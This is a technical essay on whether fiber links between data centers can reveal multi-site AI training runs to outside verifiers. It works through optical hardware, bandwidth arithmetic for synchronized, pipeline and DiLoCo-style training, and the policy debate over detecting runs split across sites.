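# Fiber links between data centers as evidence of multi-site AI training

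## What links data centers together and why the link might be evidence

AI companies produce a large model through a training run, weeks or months of computation in which thousands of chips adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to fit a body of data. A run used to happen in a single data center, but some now span several. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. A multi-site run trains one model on chips at two or more sites at once. A site is one data center, or a campus of adjoining data centers that works as a single place.

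The sites in a multi-site run have to exchange data throughout training, and between cities that data travels through optical fiber. Somebody has to lay the fiber, lease it, or buy capacity on it. An outsider who learned of the link might therefore be able to infer that the sites are training a model together. The outsiders of most interest are verifiers, meaning governments, treaty bodies or researchers trying to find out what a company is training.

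Sites usually divide the work by data parallelism. Each site holds a complete copy of the model, processes its own share of a batch of training data, and computes a gradient, which is a list of corrections to the model's parameters. The sites exchange their gradients, combine them, and apply the same result to every copy so that the copies stay identical. In synchronized training they do this at every step, so a slow connection delays every site. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that a bottleneck anywhere leaves the rest of the chips idle. The traffic can also be heavy, because a gradient has one entry for every parameter in the model.

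### Why companies split a run, and why a verifier would care

Companies split a training run across sites mainly because a single site can't get enough power. Kryś and colleagues put the largest runs of 2025 at well above 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a study by the research group Epoch AI, describes the obstacles to delivering that much power to one site. The head of the largest US utility said that some locations could readily take one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Requests to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build for a single customer that might go bankrupt. Microsoft gives land and power as its reason for putting a second training site in Atlanta, far from the first in Wisconsin. Splitting is still a second choice,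 because every long link adds a point of failure and more engineering. Epoch AI expects companies to use as much power as they can get at single sites before they connect distant ones.

Several regulatory frameworks set thresholds for training compute, the amount of computation that goes into a model, on the theory that it is a rough proxy for what the model can do. A threshold is of little use unless a verifier can find the runs that cross it. This is fairly easy when a run uses one enormous site and harder when it uses ten ordinary ones. Kryś and colleagues also warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides one run into smaller jobs at different cloud providers so that no provider sees the whole. But the pieces of a divided run still have to communicate, and the connection between them might help a verifier recover some of the evidence lost by dividing the run.

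### How a long-distance link works

Engineers classify AI computing networks by distance. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026), a paper on optical hardware, uses three categories. "Scale-up" links run from millimeters to a few meters inside a rack, "scale-out" links join racks and buildings up to about 10 km apart, and "scale-across" links join data centers tens to thousands of kilometers apart. Evidence of a multi-site training run would come from the scale-across links.

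A fiber link between data centers starts at a network switch inside the first site, where the data is still an electrical signal. A transceiver, which in newer designs is a module that plugs straight into the switch, converts the signal into laser light, and a second transceiver at the far end converts it back. Inside a data center, transceivers commonly use four levels of brightness, which gives two bits per symbol. Over long distances, they use coherent optics, which also vary the phase and polarization of the light. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a common coherent scheme that carries eight bits per symbol.

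Each long-distance transceiver uses one wavelength, or color, of light, which typically carries 400 or 800 gigabits per second (Gbps). A multiplexer combines many wavelengths onto one strand of glass, and a demultiplexer at the other end separates them. Each strand normally carries traffic in one direction, so the basic unit of a link is a pair of strands, called a fiber pair.

Glass absorbs light, so a long route needs amplifiers, which strengthen the light directly without turning it into an electrical signal. Patel and colleagues put the spacing between amplifiers at 60 to 100 km. For example, Zayo, an American fiber company, finished a 622-mile (about 1,000 km) line in the western United States in 2025 with 13 amplifier sites, or roughly one every 70 to 77 km. Noise and distortion still build up along the way, so on some routes of thousands of kilometers the operator has to regenerate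 the signal. Equipment converts the light to an electrical signal, cleans up its shape and timing, and sends it on with another set of lasers.

Linking two sites less than about 50 km apart is much simpler than building a long-haul link, which needs amplifiers along the route and racks of dedicated telecom equipment. For the shorter link, an operator can plug transceivers into the switches at both ends and join them through a passive multiplexer, which needs no power. If fiber is plentiful, the operator can skip the multiplexer and give each transceiver its own pair of fibers.

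Epoch AI assumes that one fiber pair carries 64 wavelengths of 800 Gbps each, or 51.2 terabits per second (Tbps) in each direction. That is a good working figure for current equipment, but it comes with two conditions.

- **Bands of light.** A trade-press notice, Lightwave's *Coherent* (2025), describes 800 Gbps transceivers that fit 32 Tbps into the band of wavelengths that operators normally use first, and 64 Tbps once they add a second band. With transceivers like these, 51.2 Tbps requires equipment for both bands.
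- **Distance.** Juniper, a maker of network equipment, gives its coherent modules a nominal reach of 450 km at 800 Gbps, 900 km at 600 Gbps and 1,800 km at 400 Gbps. Cisco, a competitor, advertises over 1,000 km at 800 Gbps, while noting that actual reach depends on the fiber and the design of the line. At 400 Gbps the same 64 wavelengths carry only 25.6 Tbps.

Patel and colleagues found that typical installations in 2024 aimed for 20 to 60 Tbps per fiber pair, so 51.2 Tbps is near the upper end of that range. They also note that many operators start with a few wavelengths and add more as demand grows. A verifier who counts the pairs between two sites learns the link's maximum capacity, which may be far more than it carries today.

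The delay over a fiber link depends on the speed of light in glass. *Propagation Delay*, a page from the European research network GÉANT, gives that speed as about 200,000 km per second, or two-thirds of the speed in a vacuum. At 5 microseconds per kilometer, a signal takes 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km and 10 milliseconds to make the round trip. Adding more fibers does not shorten this delay.

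The sources disagree on whether the delay matters for training. Patel and colleagues calculated a round trip of about 43 milliseconds between the US coasts, before counting any equipment, and expected delay to become the limiting factor in the long run. Epoch AI analyzed a hypothetical run over 23 sites on a 4,800 km network and found the delay minor, at 24 milliseconds compared with about five seconds of computation per step. I find Epoch AI's reasoning more persuasive for large synchronized runs, because their steps are so long.

 

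*Optical Network Digital Twin* (2025) cites a trial that trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 km apart, with 1,536 chips in each. Epoch AI attributes the project to the chipmaker Nvidia. A verifier therefore can't assume that the sites in a training run will be close together.

### Four ways to obtain a link

A company can connect two sites by digging a new fiber route, leasing dark fiber, buying wavelengths, or sending its traffic over a shared backbone.

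Digging is the slowest part of building a fiber link. In Telecompaper's *Zayo extends long-term fibre-optic cable supply contract with Corning*, Zayo's head of networks says that long-haul construction takes "years of planning, permitting and materials". Installation also accounts for most of the cost. Epoch AI uses a median of about $53,000 per kilometer for underground installation, against roughly $6,700 per kilometer for the glass and casing of 120 fiber pairs. Adding fiber to an open trench is cheap, so builders tend to lay far more than they need at the time.

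Dark fiber comes from this surplus. It is installed fiber that the owner leases or sells without equipment, leaving the customer to light it with its own. USAC's *Fiber*, a guide from the body that runs the US subsidy program for school and library connections, describes it as a lease of a specific number of strands, with the equipment paid for separately. Terms are long. ICN, a network run by the state of Illinois, for example, offers either a 20-year right of use, paid up front with yearly maintenance on top, or a lease of at least three years, paid monthly. The price hardly depends on how much data the customer sends, and the carrier Vast Networks notes that this favors customers with large and growing needs.

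A customer can also buy a wavelength, which is one fixed-speed channel between two places on a fiber whose other channels may carry other customers' traffic. The carrier handles the optics, so the customer owns no long-haul equipment. The customer pays a recurring charge that increases with speed and depends on the route.

On a shared backbone, a carrier moves many customers' traffic over the same long-distance network, and no customer has its own wavelength of light. ACG Research's *Comparing Total Cost of Ownership for Dark Fiber, Carrier Ethernet, and Wavelength* lists one such service, Carrier Ethernet, among the three main products companies buy to connect data centers. If the connection has spare capacity, an additional training run may require no new contract or hardware.

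The type of link determines where a verifier would have to look for evidence. A new route requires digging, while dark fiber and wavelengths involve contracts and equipment orders. A shared backbone may leave little evidence besides the traffic.

### Route miles and fiber miles

Companies announce the length of their networks in route miles or fiber miles, which differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands. A route mile is a mile of cable path. Fiber miles are route miles multiplied by the number of strands in the cable, so one mile of cable with 1,000 strands counts as 1,000 fiber miles.

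In April 2026 Zayo announced a program of 8,000 route miles and more than 15 million fiber miles, an average of about 1,900 strands along each route mile. The company's network as a whole had 19.9 million fiber miles on 148,000 route miles, an average of about 134 strands. The program equals about three-quarters of the network in fiber miles but about a twentieth of it in route miles.

Even the route miles overstate the new paths. Only 3,000 of the 8,000 miles are new routes; the rest are overbuilds, in which a company adds capacity along a corridor where it already has a network. When Zayo named Nvidia as its partner in August, it referred to more than 8,000 miles of "new long-haul fiber". That may be a fair description of the fiber itself, but it doesn't mean 8,000 miles of new routes. A verifier can use fiber miles to estimate potential capacity and new route miles to estimate the amount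 of construction.

### The dispute over new construction

*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, a 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, makes the case for fiber as evidence in response to the worry that governments will lose sight of large training runs once companies spread them across sites. It mainly argues that only around a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a leading model, and that each of their data centers would still be too big to hide. It adds that even if a developer made every facility small enough to escape notice, the developer would have to connect them with "huge amounts of fiber optic cables", and the construction would be easy to track.

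The article gives no figure for how much cable that would be. Its conclusion holds only if the sites exchange a great deal of data and the fiber already in the ground can't carry it.

Low-communication training, in which copies of a model work alone for many steps between exchanges, challenges the premise that multi-site training needs high-capacity links. Kryś and colleagues report that such methods often cut the need for synchronization by as much as a factor of 500. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how a team at Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbps, less than 1% of the capacity of a single 800 Gbps wavelength. Douillard writes that existing internet connectivity between data centers can more or less supply that bandwidth without new custom infrastructure.

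Epoch AI's hypothetical synchronized run would need 6 million Gbps between neighboring sites, or about 120 fiber pairs. That is more than a million times Google's figure, and most of the gap comes from model size, since Epoch AI's model has 72 trillion parameters, 6,000 times as many as Google's. If the low-communication method's traffic grew in proportion to model size, a model with 72 trillion parameters would need about 30 Tbps, which fits on one pair. This is a crude extrapolation from a small model, and Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) already measures large training jobs in trillions of parameters.

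The second condition depends on the route. Kryś and colleagues point to the large stock of dark fiber in the United States as a way to link distant sites even when traffic is heavy. Routes in Zayo's new program average more than 900 pairs, and on a route like those, 120 pairs would be about an eighth of the fiber. On a route with 134 strands (67 pairs), the average for Zayo's network, the cable would hold too few pairs, and someone would have to build more.

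Transformer acknowledged that its argument might not last, because a shift toward reinforcement learning could remove the need for big fiber projects. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score, needs fewer updates between chips than training on scraped text. A later Epoch AI study found that training over the ordinary internet was technically feasible at the scale of the leading models, but considered it unlikely that the independent groups that train this way would gather enough computing power this decade. On that view, large companies are the developers best placed to do without new fiber, and a verifier could still look for their chips and buildings.

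## How much data synchronized training sends between sites

In synchronized training, each site sends its neighbor roughly one gradient per step. The link capacity this requires depends on the size of the gradient, the time the operator allows for sending it, and the length of the route. A verifier who can estimate all three can work out how much fiber a run would need and whether an existing cable could carry the traffic.

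### One training step

The operator divides each batch among the sites in proportion to their computing power. In the forward pass, each site's copy of the model makes predictions from its share of the data. In the backward pass, the chips work back from the errors, layer by layer, to calculate the site's local gradient. The sites then have to combine their local gradients.

Engineers call the combining operation an all-reduce. Each site starts with its own gradient and ends with the sum of all of them. Epoch AI assumes a ring in which each site communicates only with its two neighbors, because traffic would grow quickly with the number of sites if every site sent its gradient to every other. Each site splits its gradient into as many pieces as there are sites. For each piece, partial sums travel around the ring in both directions, and each site adds its own numbers as they pass. The two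 partial sums meet at a site halfway around, which then has the complete total for that piece and sends it back in both directions. Different pieces start at different sites, so all the links are busy at once.

With M sites, N parameters and b bits per parameter, each link carries this much data in each direction:

data per link = (M − 1)/M × N × b

For 23 sites the fraction is 22/23, so each link carries almost exactly one gradient, and adding more sites barely changes that. Two sites joined by a single link also send one gradient each way. Chen, Kubicek and colleagues (2025), in *CrossPipe*, calculate this case as two rounds. In the first, each site sends half of its gradient to the other, which adds it to the same half of its own. In the second, each site sends back the half it has summed.

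A site contains thousands of chips and usually several copies of the model, but it combines their gradients before sending them to other sites. In NVIDIA's method, a hierarchical all-reduce, the chips within each site first add up their gradients, so that each chip holds one slice of the site's total. The sites then exchange matching slices, and each site distributes the result internally. Google trained Gemini in a similar way. According to *multicluster training*, a set of engineering notes, each group of 4,096 chips held one copy of the model, and the groups exchanged gradients both within and between data centers.

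As a result, most of a run's traffic stays within a building. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains models on more than 100,000 chips in several data center buildings, with data parallelism between the buildings. Only 11.3% of the total traffic crosses between buildings.

### Exchange time and bandwidth

The time an exchange takes has two parts:

exchange time = delay over the route + bits sent / bandwidth

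Only the second part depends on the amount of fiber. It is the time needed to push all the bits onto the link, and it halves when the bandwidth doubles. Turned around, the formula gives the bandwidth that an operator has to provide:

bandwidth = bits sent / (time allowed − delay)

The time allowed for the exchange is short because the chips may sit idle until it finishes. Epoch AI limits the exchange to 5% of the computing time, so a 100-day run takes at most 105 days. A looser limit would require less fiber, but a company that can get the fiber has little reason to economize on it, because idle chips cost far more. The racks in Epoch AI's example cost about $150 billion, so leaving them idle 5% of the time is like leaving $7.5 billion of hardware unused. The whole network adds less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers.

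But the chips don't have to sit idle for the entire exchange. The backward pass computes the last layer's gradient first, and a site can send that gradient while it computes the others. Li and colleagues report that in Meta's setup only the first layer's exchange is fully exposed, meaning that it overlaps with no computation. If a run could overlap the whole exchange with computation, the sites would have the full step to send the gradient, instead of 5% of it, and would need only about a twentieth of the bandwidth.

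Complete overlap is hard to achieve in practice. A site normally processes its share of the batch in many small portions, called microbatches, and adds up the gradient as it goes. In the schedules that Chen and colleagues model, the exchange for any part of the neural network has to wait for the last microbatch, when most of the step has passed. The bandwidth needed with full overlap is therefore best treated as a lower limit. A link with less bandwidth can't deliver one full gradient per step under any schedule, so the operator would have to compress the gradient or synchronize less often.

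*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) argues that training should stay as close to synchronous as possible, but that long, low-capacity links would leave the chips idle for too long. Part of its proposed remedy is in the network. Equipment at the edge of each site adds up incoming gradients before they enter, which saves inbound bandwidth, and the network copies outgoing data only where routes divide, which saves outbound bandwidth. This hardware would matter most with many sites, where several streams would otherwise arrive at once.

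### How batch size sets the length of a step

The length of a training step matters as much as the size of the model, because the time allowed for an exchange is a share of the step. A step's length depends on how much data the sites process between updates and how fast they process it. With a fixed cluster, doubling the batch doubles the length of the step and halves the number of exchanges.

A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how the parameters should change, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, the extra accuracy is hardly worth the computation. Epoch AI relies on a 2025 study, which found that this size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. For 2,000 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), this suggests a batch of 1.1 billion tokens. The run would then take about 1.8 million steps, so finishing in 100 days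 would allow about 4.8 seconds per step.

That batch size is a long extrapolation, and I think it is the least certain number in Epoch AI's calculation. The largest batch used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Epoch AI cites for comparison, was 63 million tokens, and Li and colleagues put the critical batch size of recent models at tens of millions. With batches of 63 million tokens, the same run would need about 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each. Five percent of a step is 14 milliseconds, less than the 24 milliseconds light needs to get around the network, so without overlap, no amount of fiber would meet the target. Whether delay matters for synchronized training therefore depends heavily on how large a batch the model can use.

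Smaller runs put less load on the network. A company training on 30 trillion tokens, about the amount used for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, in batches of 63 million would need about 476,000 steps. If the run took 100 days, each step would last 18 seconds, and the sites would have 0.9 seconds for each exchange under the 5% rule.

### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI calls its example a worst-case stress test. It assumes 10 gigawatts of power spread over sites next to 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km ring of fiber. The sites hold about 51,000 racks with 3.7 million chips in total. Training a model with 72 trillion parameters on them takes 100 days and about 100 times as much computation as Grok 4, the largest known training run when Epoch AI did the analysis in 2025.

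The calculation goes as follows, with the step rounded to 5 seconds:

1. The gradient has 72 trillion entries of 16 bits each, or about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1,000 terabits).
2. The sites have 5% of 5 seconds, or 250 milliseconds, to exchange it.
3. Light needs 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 km. Equipment at the sites adds less than a millisecond in total.
4. That leaves 226 milliseconds for sending the data, which requires at least 5.1 petabits per second (Pbps).
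5. Epoch AI chooses 6 Pbps in each direction, which brings the exchange down to about 220 milliseconds.
6. At 51.2 Tbps per fiber pair, 6 Pbps takes 117 pairs, which Epoch AI rounds to 120.

For comparison, the MAREA cable under the Atlantic carries 200 Tbps, a thirtieth as much. The data centers could handle the traffic. Even the smallest of the 23 sites would have about 1,530 racks, each with 28.8 Tbps of external network capacity, for a total of 44 Pbps. That is enough to send 6 Pbps to each neighbor, with plenty left for traffic between buildings.

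The figure of 120 pairs depends heavily on two of the assumptions. One is that the exchange doesn't overlap with computation at all. With full overlap, the sites would have 5 seconds to send the same 1.15 petabits, so they would need only 230 Tbps, which five pairs could carry.

The other assumption is that the model is a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some of the parameters, here 4 trillion out of 72 trillion. The computation per token depends on the 4 trillion, but the tokens in a batch together use all the experts, so the gradient covers all 72 trillion. A dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, would have 4 trillion parameters for the same computation per token. Its gradient would be one eighteenth the size, and six fiber pairs would be enough without any overlap. Two runs with the same chips and power consumption can therefore differ by a factor of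 18 in the data they exchange.

### A trillion parameters at two sites

A better example of what a verifier might look for is a smaller run in which two sites 1,000 km apart train a one-trillion-parameter model with 16-bit gradients and 5-second steps. The gradient is 16 terabits. The round trip takes 10 milliseconds, which leaves 240 of the 250 milliseconds for sending data.

With no overlap, the link needs 16 terabits / 0.24 seconds, or about 67 Tbps, in each direction. That is 84 wavelengths of 800 Gbps, which fit on two fiber pairs. With full overlap, the sites only have to move 16 terabits every 5 seconds, or 3.2 Tbps, which takes four wavelengths, or a sixteenth of one pair.

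The table varies one assumption at a time and otherwise uses the same two sites, the 5% limit, 800 Gbps wavelengths and 64 wavelengths per pair. All rates are for one direction. The full-overlap column gives only the average rate needed to send one gradient per step.

| Case | Data per step | Bandwidth with no overlap | Bandwidth with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 16 bits, 5-second steps | 16 Tb | 67 Tbps: 84 wavelengths, 2 pairs | 3.2 Tbps: 4 wavelengths, 1 pair |
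| 340 billion parameters | 5.4 Tb | 23 Tbps: 29 wavelengths, 1 pair | 1.1 Tbps: 2 wavelengths, 1 pair |
| 10 trillion parameters | 160 Tb | 667 Tbps: 834 wavelengths, 14 pairs | 32 Tbps: 40 wavelengths, 1 pair |
| 8-bit gradients | 8 Tb | 33 Tbps: 42 wavelengths, 1 pair | 1.6 Tbps: 2 wavelengths, 1 pair |
| 32-bit gradients | 32 Tb | 133 Tbps: 167 wavelengths, 3 pairs | 6.4 Tbps: 8 wavelengths, 1 pair |
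| 1-second steps | 16 Tb | 400 Tbps: 500 wavelengths, 8 pairs | 16 Tbps: 20 wavelengths, 1 pair |
| 20-second steps | 16 Tb | 16 Tbps: 21 wavelengths, 1 pair | 0.8 Tbps: 1 wavelength, 1 pair |
| 2 trillion parameters, 18-second steps | 32 Tb | 36 Tbps: 45 wavelengths, 1 pair | 1.8 Tbps: 3 wavelengths, 1 pair |
| Epoch AI's 72 trillion parameters, 23 sites | 1,152 Tb | 6,000 Tbps: 7,500 wavelengths, about 120 pairs | 230 Tbps: 288 wavelengths, 5 pairs |

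The required bandwidth rises almost in proportion to model size and bits per parameter. Step time has a stronger effect when steps are short. Shortening steps from 5 seconds to 1 second raises the requirement sixfold rather than fivefold, because the 10-millisecond delay then takes a fifth of the time allowed.

The number of bits used for each gradient value is partly a choice. Epoch AI assumes that the chips compute with 8-bit numbers but add up gradients in 16 bits. Patel and colleagues used 32 bits in their 2024 estimate. At that precision, the gradients of a hypothetical model with 100 trillion parameters take up 400 terabytes. Exchanging them would take 0.64 seconds at 5 Pbps, which they considered plausible between campuses in one region, and 3.2 seconds at 1 Pbps, the most they considered plausible between regions. Using fewer bits saves bandwidth but may harm the training. Li and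 colleagues consider only lossless ways to reduce traffic, because the people who develop and debug Meta's models don't want the network to change their results.

Most of the cases in the table need three fiber pairs or fewer, even without overlap. The average route in Zayo's network has 67 pairs, so such a run could use a small part of an existing cable. New construction would be likely only for much larger models or very short steps, or on routes where little fiber is free.

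The number of pairs is less certain than the bandwidth. At 1,000 km, an operator may have to use 400 Gbps wavelengths instead of 800, and 67 Tbps would then take three pairs. The cloud company WhiteFiber has joined two data centers 83 km apart with 12 strands of dark fiber, or six pairs (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). The link's tested bandwidth is 136 Tbps in one direction (Haim, *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment*), or about 23 Tbps per pair, less than half of the 51.2 Tbps that Epoch AI assumes. At that rate, the 72-trillion-parameter run would need about 265 pairs. A verifier who infers bandwidth from a fiber count should allow for an error of at least a factor of two.

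### Tests of gradient exchange over distance

In the best-documented long-distance test, NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter model, across two data centers 1,000 km apart. It first measured the training speed of 3,072 chips in a single Chicago data center, then split the same number of chips evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. NVIDIA used a hierarchical all-reduce and divided the exchange between the sites into chunks, which were sent while the chips were computing. Training ran at over 96% of its single-site speed, and the share of the chips' theoretical computing power used for training fell from 51% to 49%.

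The measured round trip was 21 milliseconds, twice what 1,000 km of fiber would cause, so the cable probably took an indirect route or the equipment added delay. The delay hardly slowed the run. The test is less useful for checking the bandwidth formula, since NVIDIA doesn't give the link's capacity or how long each step took.

Haim reports that training across the two sites on the WhiteFiber link ran at close to single-site speed, with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. Haim works for DriveNets, which supplied the network equipment. The result is what one would expect from the formula. At 136 Tbps, two sites could exchange the gradient of a trillion-parameter model in about 120 milliseconds, well within the limit for a 5-second step.

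Both the formula and these tests assume a link that loses very little data. A sender has to resend any lost packet, and detecting the loss takes longer over a long route. Epoch AI expects about one retry per exchange, adding roughly a millisecond. That may be optimistic, because Li and colleagues report that links between regions on Meta's network lose packets at more than 20 times the rate of links inside a building.

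In their simulation of a 100,000-chip run, distance slowed training more when the link lost packets. Raising the one-way delay from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond, equivalent to about 200 km of fiber, made each step 7% longer with no packet loss and 30% longer when 0.02% of packets were lost. The simulated network used a common protocol called Go-Back-N, in which the sender resends the missing packet and everything it sent afterwards. Epoch AI assumed a protocol that resends only the missing packet, which explains part of the difference.

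Operators can prevent much of the loss by giving the switches at each end more memory to hold bursts of traffic they would otherwise drop. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) notes that the memory required grows with the amount of data in transit and far exceeds what ordinary switches have. In the trillion-parameter example, sending 67 Tbps over a link with a 10-millisecond round trip puts about 83 gigabytes in transit. WhiteFiber's link uses switches with deep buffers for this reason.

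### Splitting the layers between sites

An alternative to data parallelism is pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds only some of the model's layers. For every microbatch, the site with the early layers sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the site with the later layers. During the backward pass, the later site returns the gradients for those activations. Each parameter exists at only one site, so the sites don't have to exchange parameter gradients for the whole model.

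This changes what determines the traffic. The activations for one token are a list of numbers whose length is the width of the model, and the sites send one such list per token in each direction. Assuming the data crosses between the sites only once in each pass, the two methods compare like this:

data parallelism: parameters × bits per number

pipeline parallelism: tokens in the batch × width × bits per number

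Pipeline and data parallelism send the same amount of data when the number of tokens in a batch equals the model's parameter count divided by its width. With smaller batches, pipeline parallelism sends less. According to Chen and colleagues, the batch size at which the two are equal is about 25 million tokens for Llama 3 405B, a dense model, and about 96 million for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million tokens, so splitting its layers between two sites would require sending about two-thirds as much data as keeping a full copy at each.

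Chen and colleagues simulated training Llama 3 405B across two sites with pipeline parallelism and with data parallelism. One-way delays between 4 and 128 milliseconds had little effect, but bandwidth had a large effect. At 4 gigabytes per second (32 Gbps), pipeline parallelism was up to 3.05 times as fast as data parallelism. The advantage shrank as bandwidth grew and was negligible above 1,024 gigabytes per second (about 8 Tbps). The comparison is somewhat unfair to data parallelism because it assumes that none of the gradient exchange between sites overlaps with computation.

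The pipeline's low bandwidth requirement is more important for a verifier. With 64 gigabytes per second (512 Gbps) between sites, training a model with 405 billion parameters was only 1.3 times slower than at a single site. That bandwidth is less than the capacity of one 800 Gbps wavelength.

In a pipeline, a late delivery from one site leaves the next site idle, and the delays can accumulate over many microbatches. The scheduling system *CrossPipe* reorders the work to fill these gaps. Chen and colleagues tested it on a single supercomputer, adding artificial delays and limiting the bandwidth to imitate two sites. It cut training time by up to 33.6% compared with conventional schedules that used the same amount of memory.

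Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *GeoPipe*, using 64 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips spread over three data center regions and connected by 3.2 Tbps of optical capacity over 120 km. They trained versions of Llama 2 with 13 billion and 72 billion parameters. The chips together held a single copy of the model, so only activations and their corrections crossed between regions.

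While data is in transit, GeoPipe lets a site start extra forward passes before it receives the results of earlier ones. Chip memory limits how many extra passes it can start. Compared with a standard schedule, GeoPipe cut the share of time that chips spent idle by up to 78.91% and shortened the average step by about 9.1%. These figures suggest that chips were idle for only around a tenth of each step under the standard schedule. The experiment used 64 chips, so it is weak evidence of how the method would work in a run a thousand times larger.

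Li and colleagues found that whether data parallelism or pipeline parallelism is faster depends on the model. They tested both on clusters joined by a link with a sixteenth of the capacity needed to serve all the chips at full speed. Data parallelism was 28% faster for a dense model with 17 billion parameters, while pipeline parallelism was 49% faster for a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion parameters and 128 experts.

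The result for the dense model seems to conflict with that of Chen and colleagues, but the two groups arranged their pipelines differently. The schedules that did best over slow links in *CrossPipe* give each site one continuous block of layers, so a microbatch crosses between sites once in each pass. Meta's production schedule assigns layers in rotation, which keeps the chips busier inside a building but can cause hundreds of crossings between sites per step. Batch size also mattered. When Li and colleagues halved the batch for the dense model, the gap closed, and with still smaller batches the pipeline was faster.

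Companies training large mixture-of-experts models therefore have a reason to split layers between sites when bandwidth is scarce. In such a run, a verifier could infer little about the model's total size from the link's capacity, because adding experts enlarges the gradient but doesn't change the amount of activation data sent over the link.

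## How training with rare synchronization reduces the traffic

Low-communication training needs less bandwidth because each site trains its own copy of the model for tens or hundreds of steps before sending the others the total change, instead of sending a gradient at every step. Most of these methods build on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023.

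### The DiLoCo algorithm

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, divide a training run into rounds. A round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same shared model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, called inner steps. It uses an ordinary training method and sends nothing to the other sites.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from those of the shared model. The result has one number per parameter, like a gradient, but it covers H steps of change.
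4. The sites average these differences.
5. They apply the average to the old shared model as if it were a gradient. This is the outer update. It includes momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds.
6. Every site replaces its copy with the new shared model and begins the next round.

In symbols, if θ is the shared model and θₘ is the copy at site m after H inner steps:

difference at site m = θ − θₘ

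new shared model = outer update(θ, average of the differences)

Simply averaging the copies instead of using the outer update gives a noticeably worse model. Even with the outer update, the copies drift apart during the inner steps, so DiLoCo's final model differs from the one synchronized training would produce and may be worse.

In the original experiment, eight workers trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged differences every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for synchronized training on the same amount of data and computation. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Lengthening the gap between exchanges from 50 to 1,000 steps cut communication by a factor of 20 and raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

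These models were tiny, with at most 400 million parameters. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) repeated the method with 1.1 billion parameters and four workers, and exchanges took up 6.9% of the training time. The startup Prime Intellect then used the method over the internet to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens.

### From fewer exchanges to less bandwidth

Each exchange is as large as one in synchronized training, as *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) points out. The saving comes from spreading that cost over H steps:

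average bandwidth = parameters × bits per number / (H × step time)

Plain DiLoCo needs a faster link than its average traffic suggests, because the sites send everything at once and wait for the result, then leave the link idle while they compute. If the sites can spend only 5% as long waiting as computing, the link has to be about 20 times as fast as the average.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) removes most of this burst. It divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges different fragments at different steps. The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps late, which has little effect on quality.

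Compression reduces the traffic further. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a 2-billion-parameter model. Cutting each number sent from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's prediction error by only 0.09%. The error rose by 32% with 2 bits and by 83% with 1 bit.

Some methods also relax the averaging. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies stay slightly different instead of making them identical after every round, so less of the communication holds up training. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* proposes that sites exchange updates within small groups whose membership changes from round to round.

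The table applies the formula to the earlier example of two sites training a one-trillion-parameter model with 5-second steps. Its figures are calculated, not measured. The burst rates allow for the 10-millisecond round trip, which makes a visible difference only in the first row, for synchronized training, where it raises the burst rate from 64 Tbps (20 times the average) to 67 Tbps.

| Steps between exchanges | Sent in one burst, 5% waiting | Spread evenly, 16-bit | Spread evenly, 4-bit |
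|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 Tbps | 3.2 Tbps | — |
| 24 | 2.7 Tbps | 133 Gbps | 33 Gbps |
| 100 | 640 Gbps | 32 Gbps | 8 Gbps |
| 500 | 128 Gbps | 6.4 Gbps | 1.6 Gbps |

If sites exchange data at most once every 24 steps and spread the traffic evenly over time, it fits well within a single 800 Gbps wavelength. If they send it in bursts, one wavelength is still enough for an exchange every 100 steps. Synchronized training without overlap needs 67 Tbps, or 84 wavelengths.

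The saving looks smaller when the synchronized run already overlaps most of its communication with computation. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston et al., 2025) simulated a 405-billion-parameter model with 26-second steps. Synchronized training needed 324 Gbps to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while DiLoCo needed 34 Gbps with 100 inner steps and 13 Gbps with 300. With 100 inner steps, DiLoCo therefore reduced total traffic a hundredfold but the required link speed only about tenfold, probably because this version still sends its updates in bursts.

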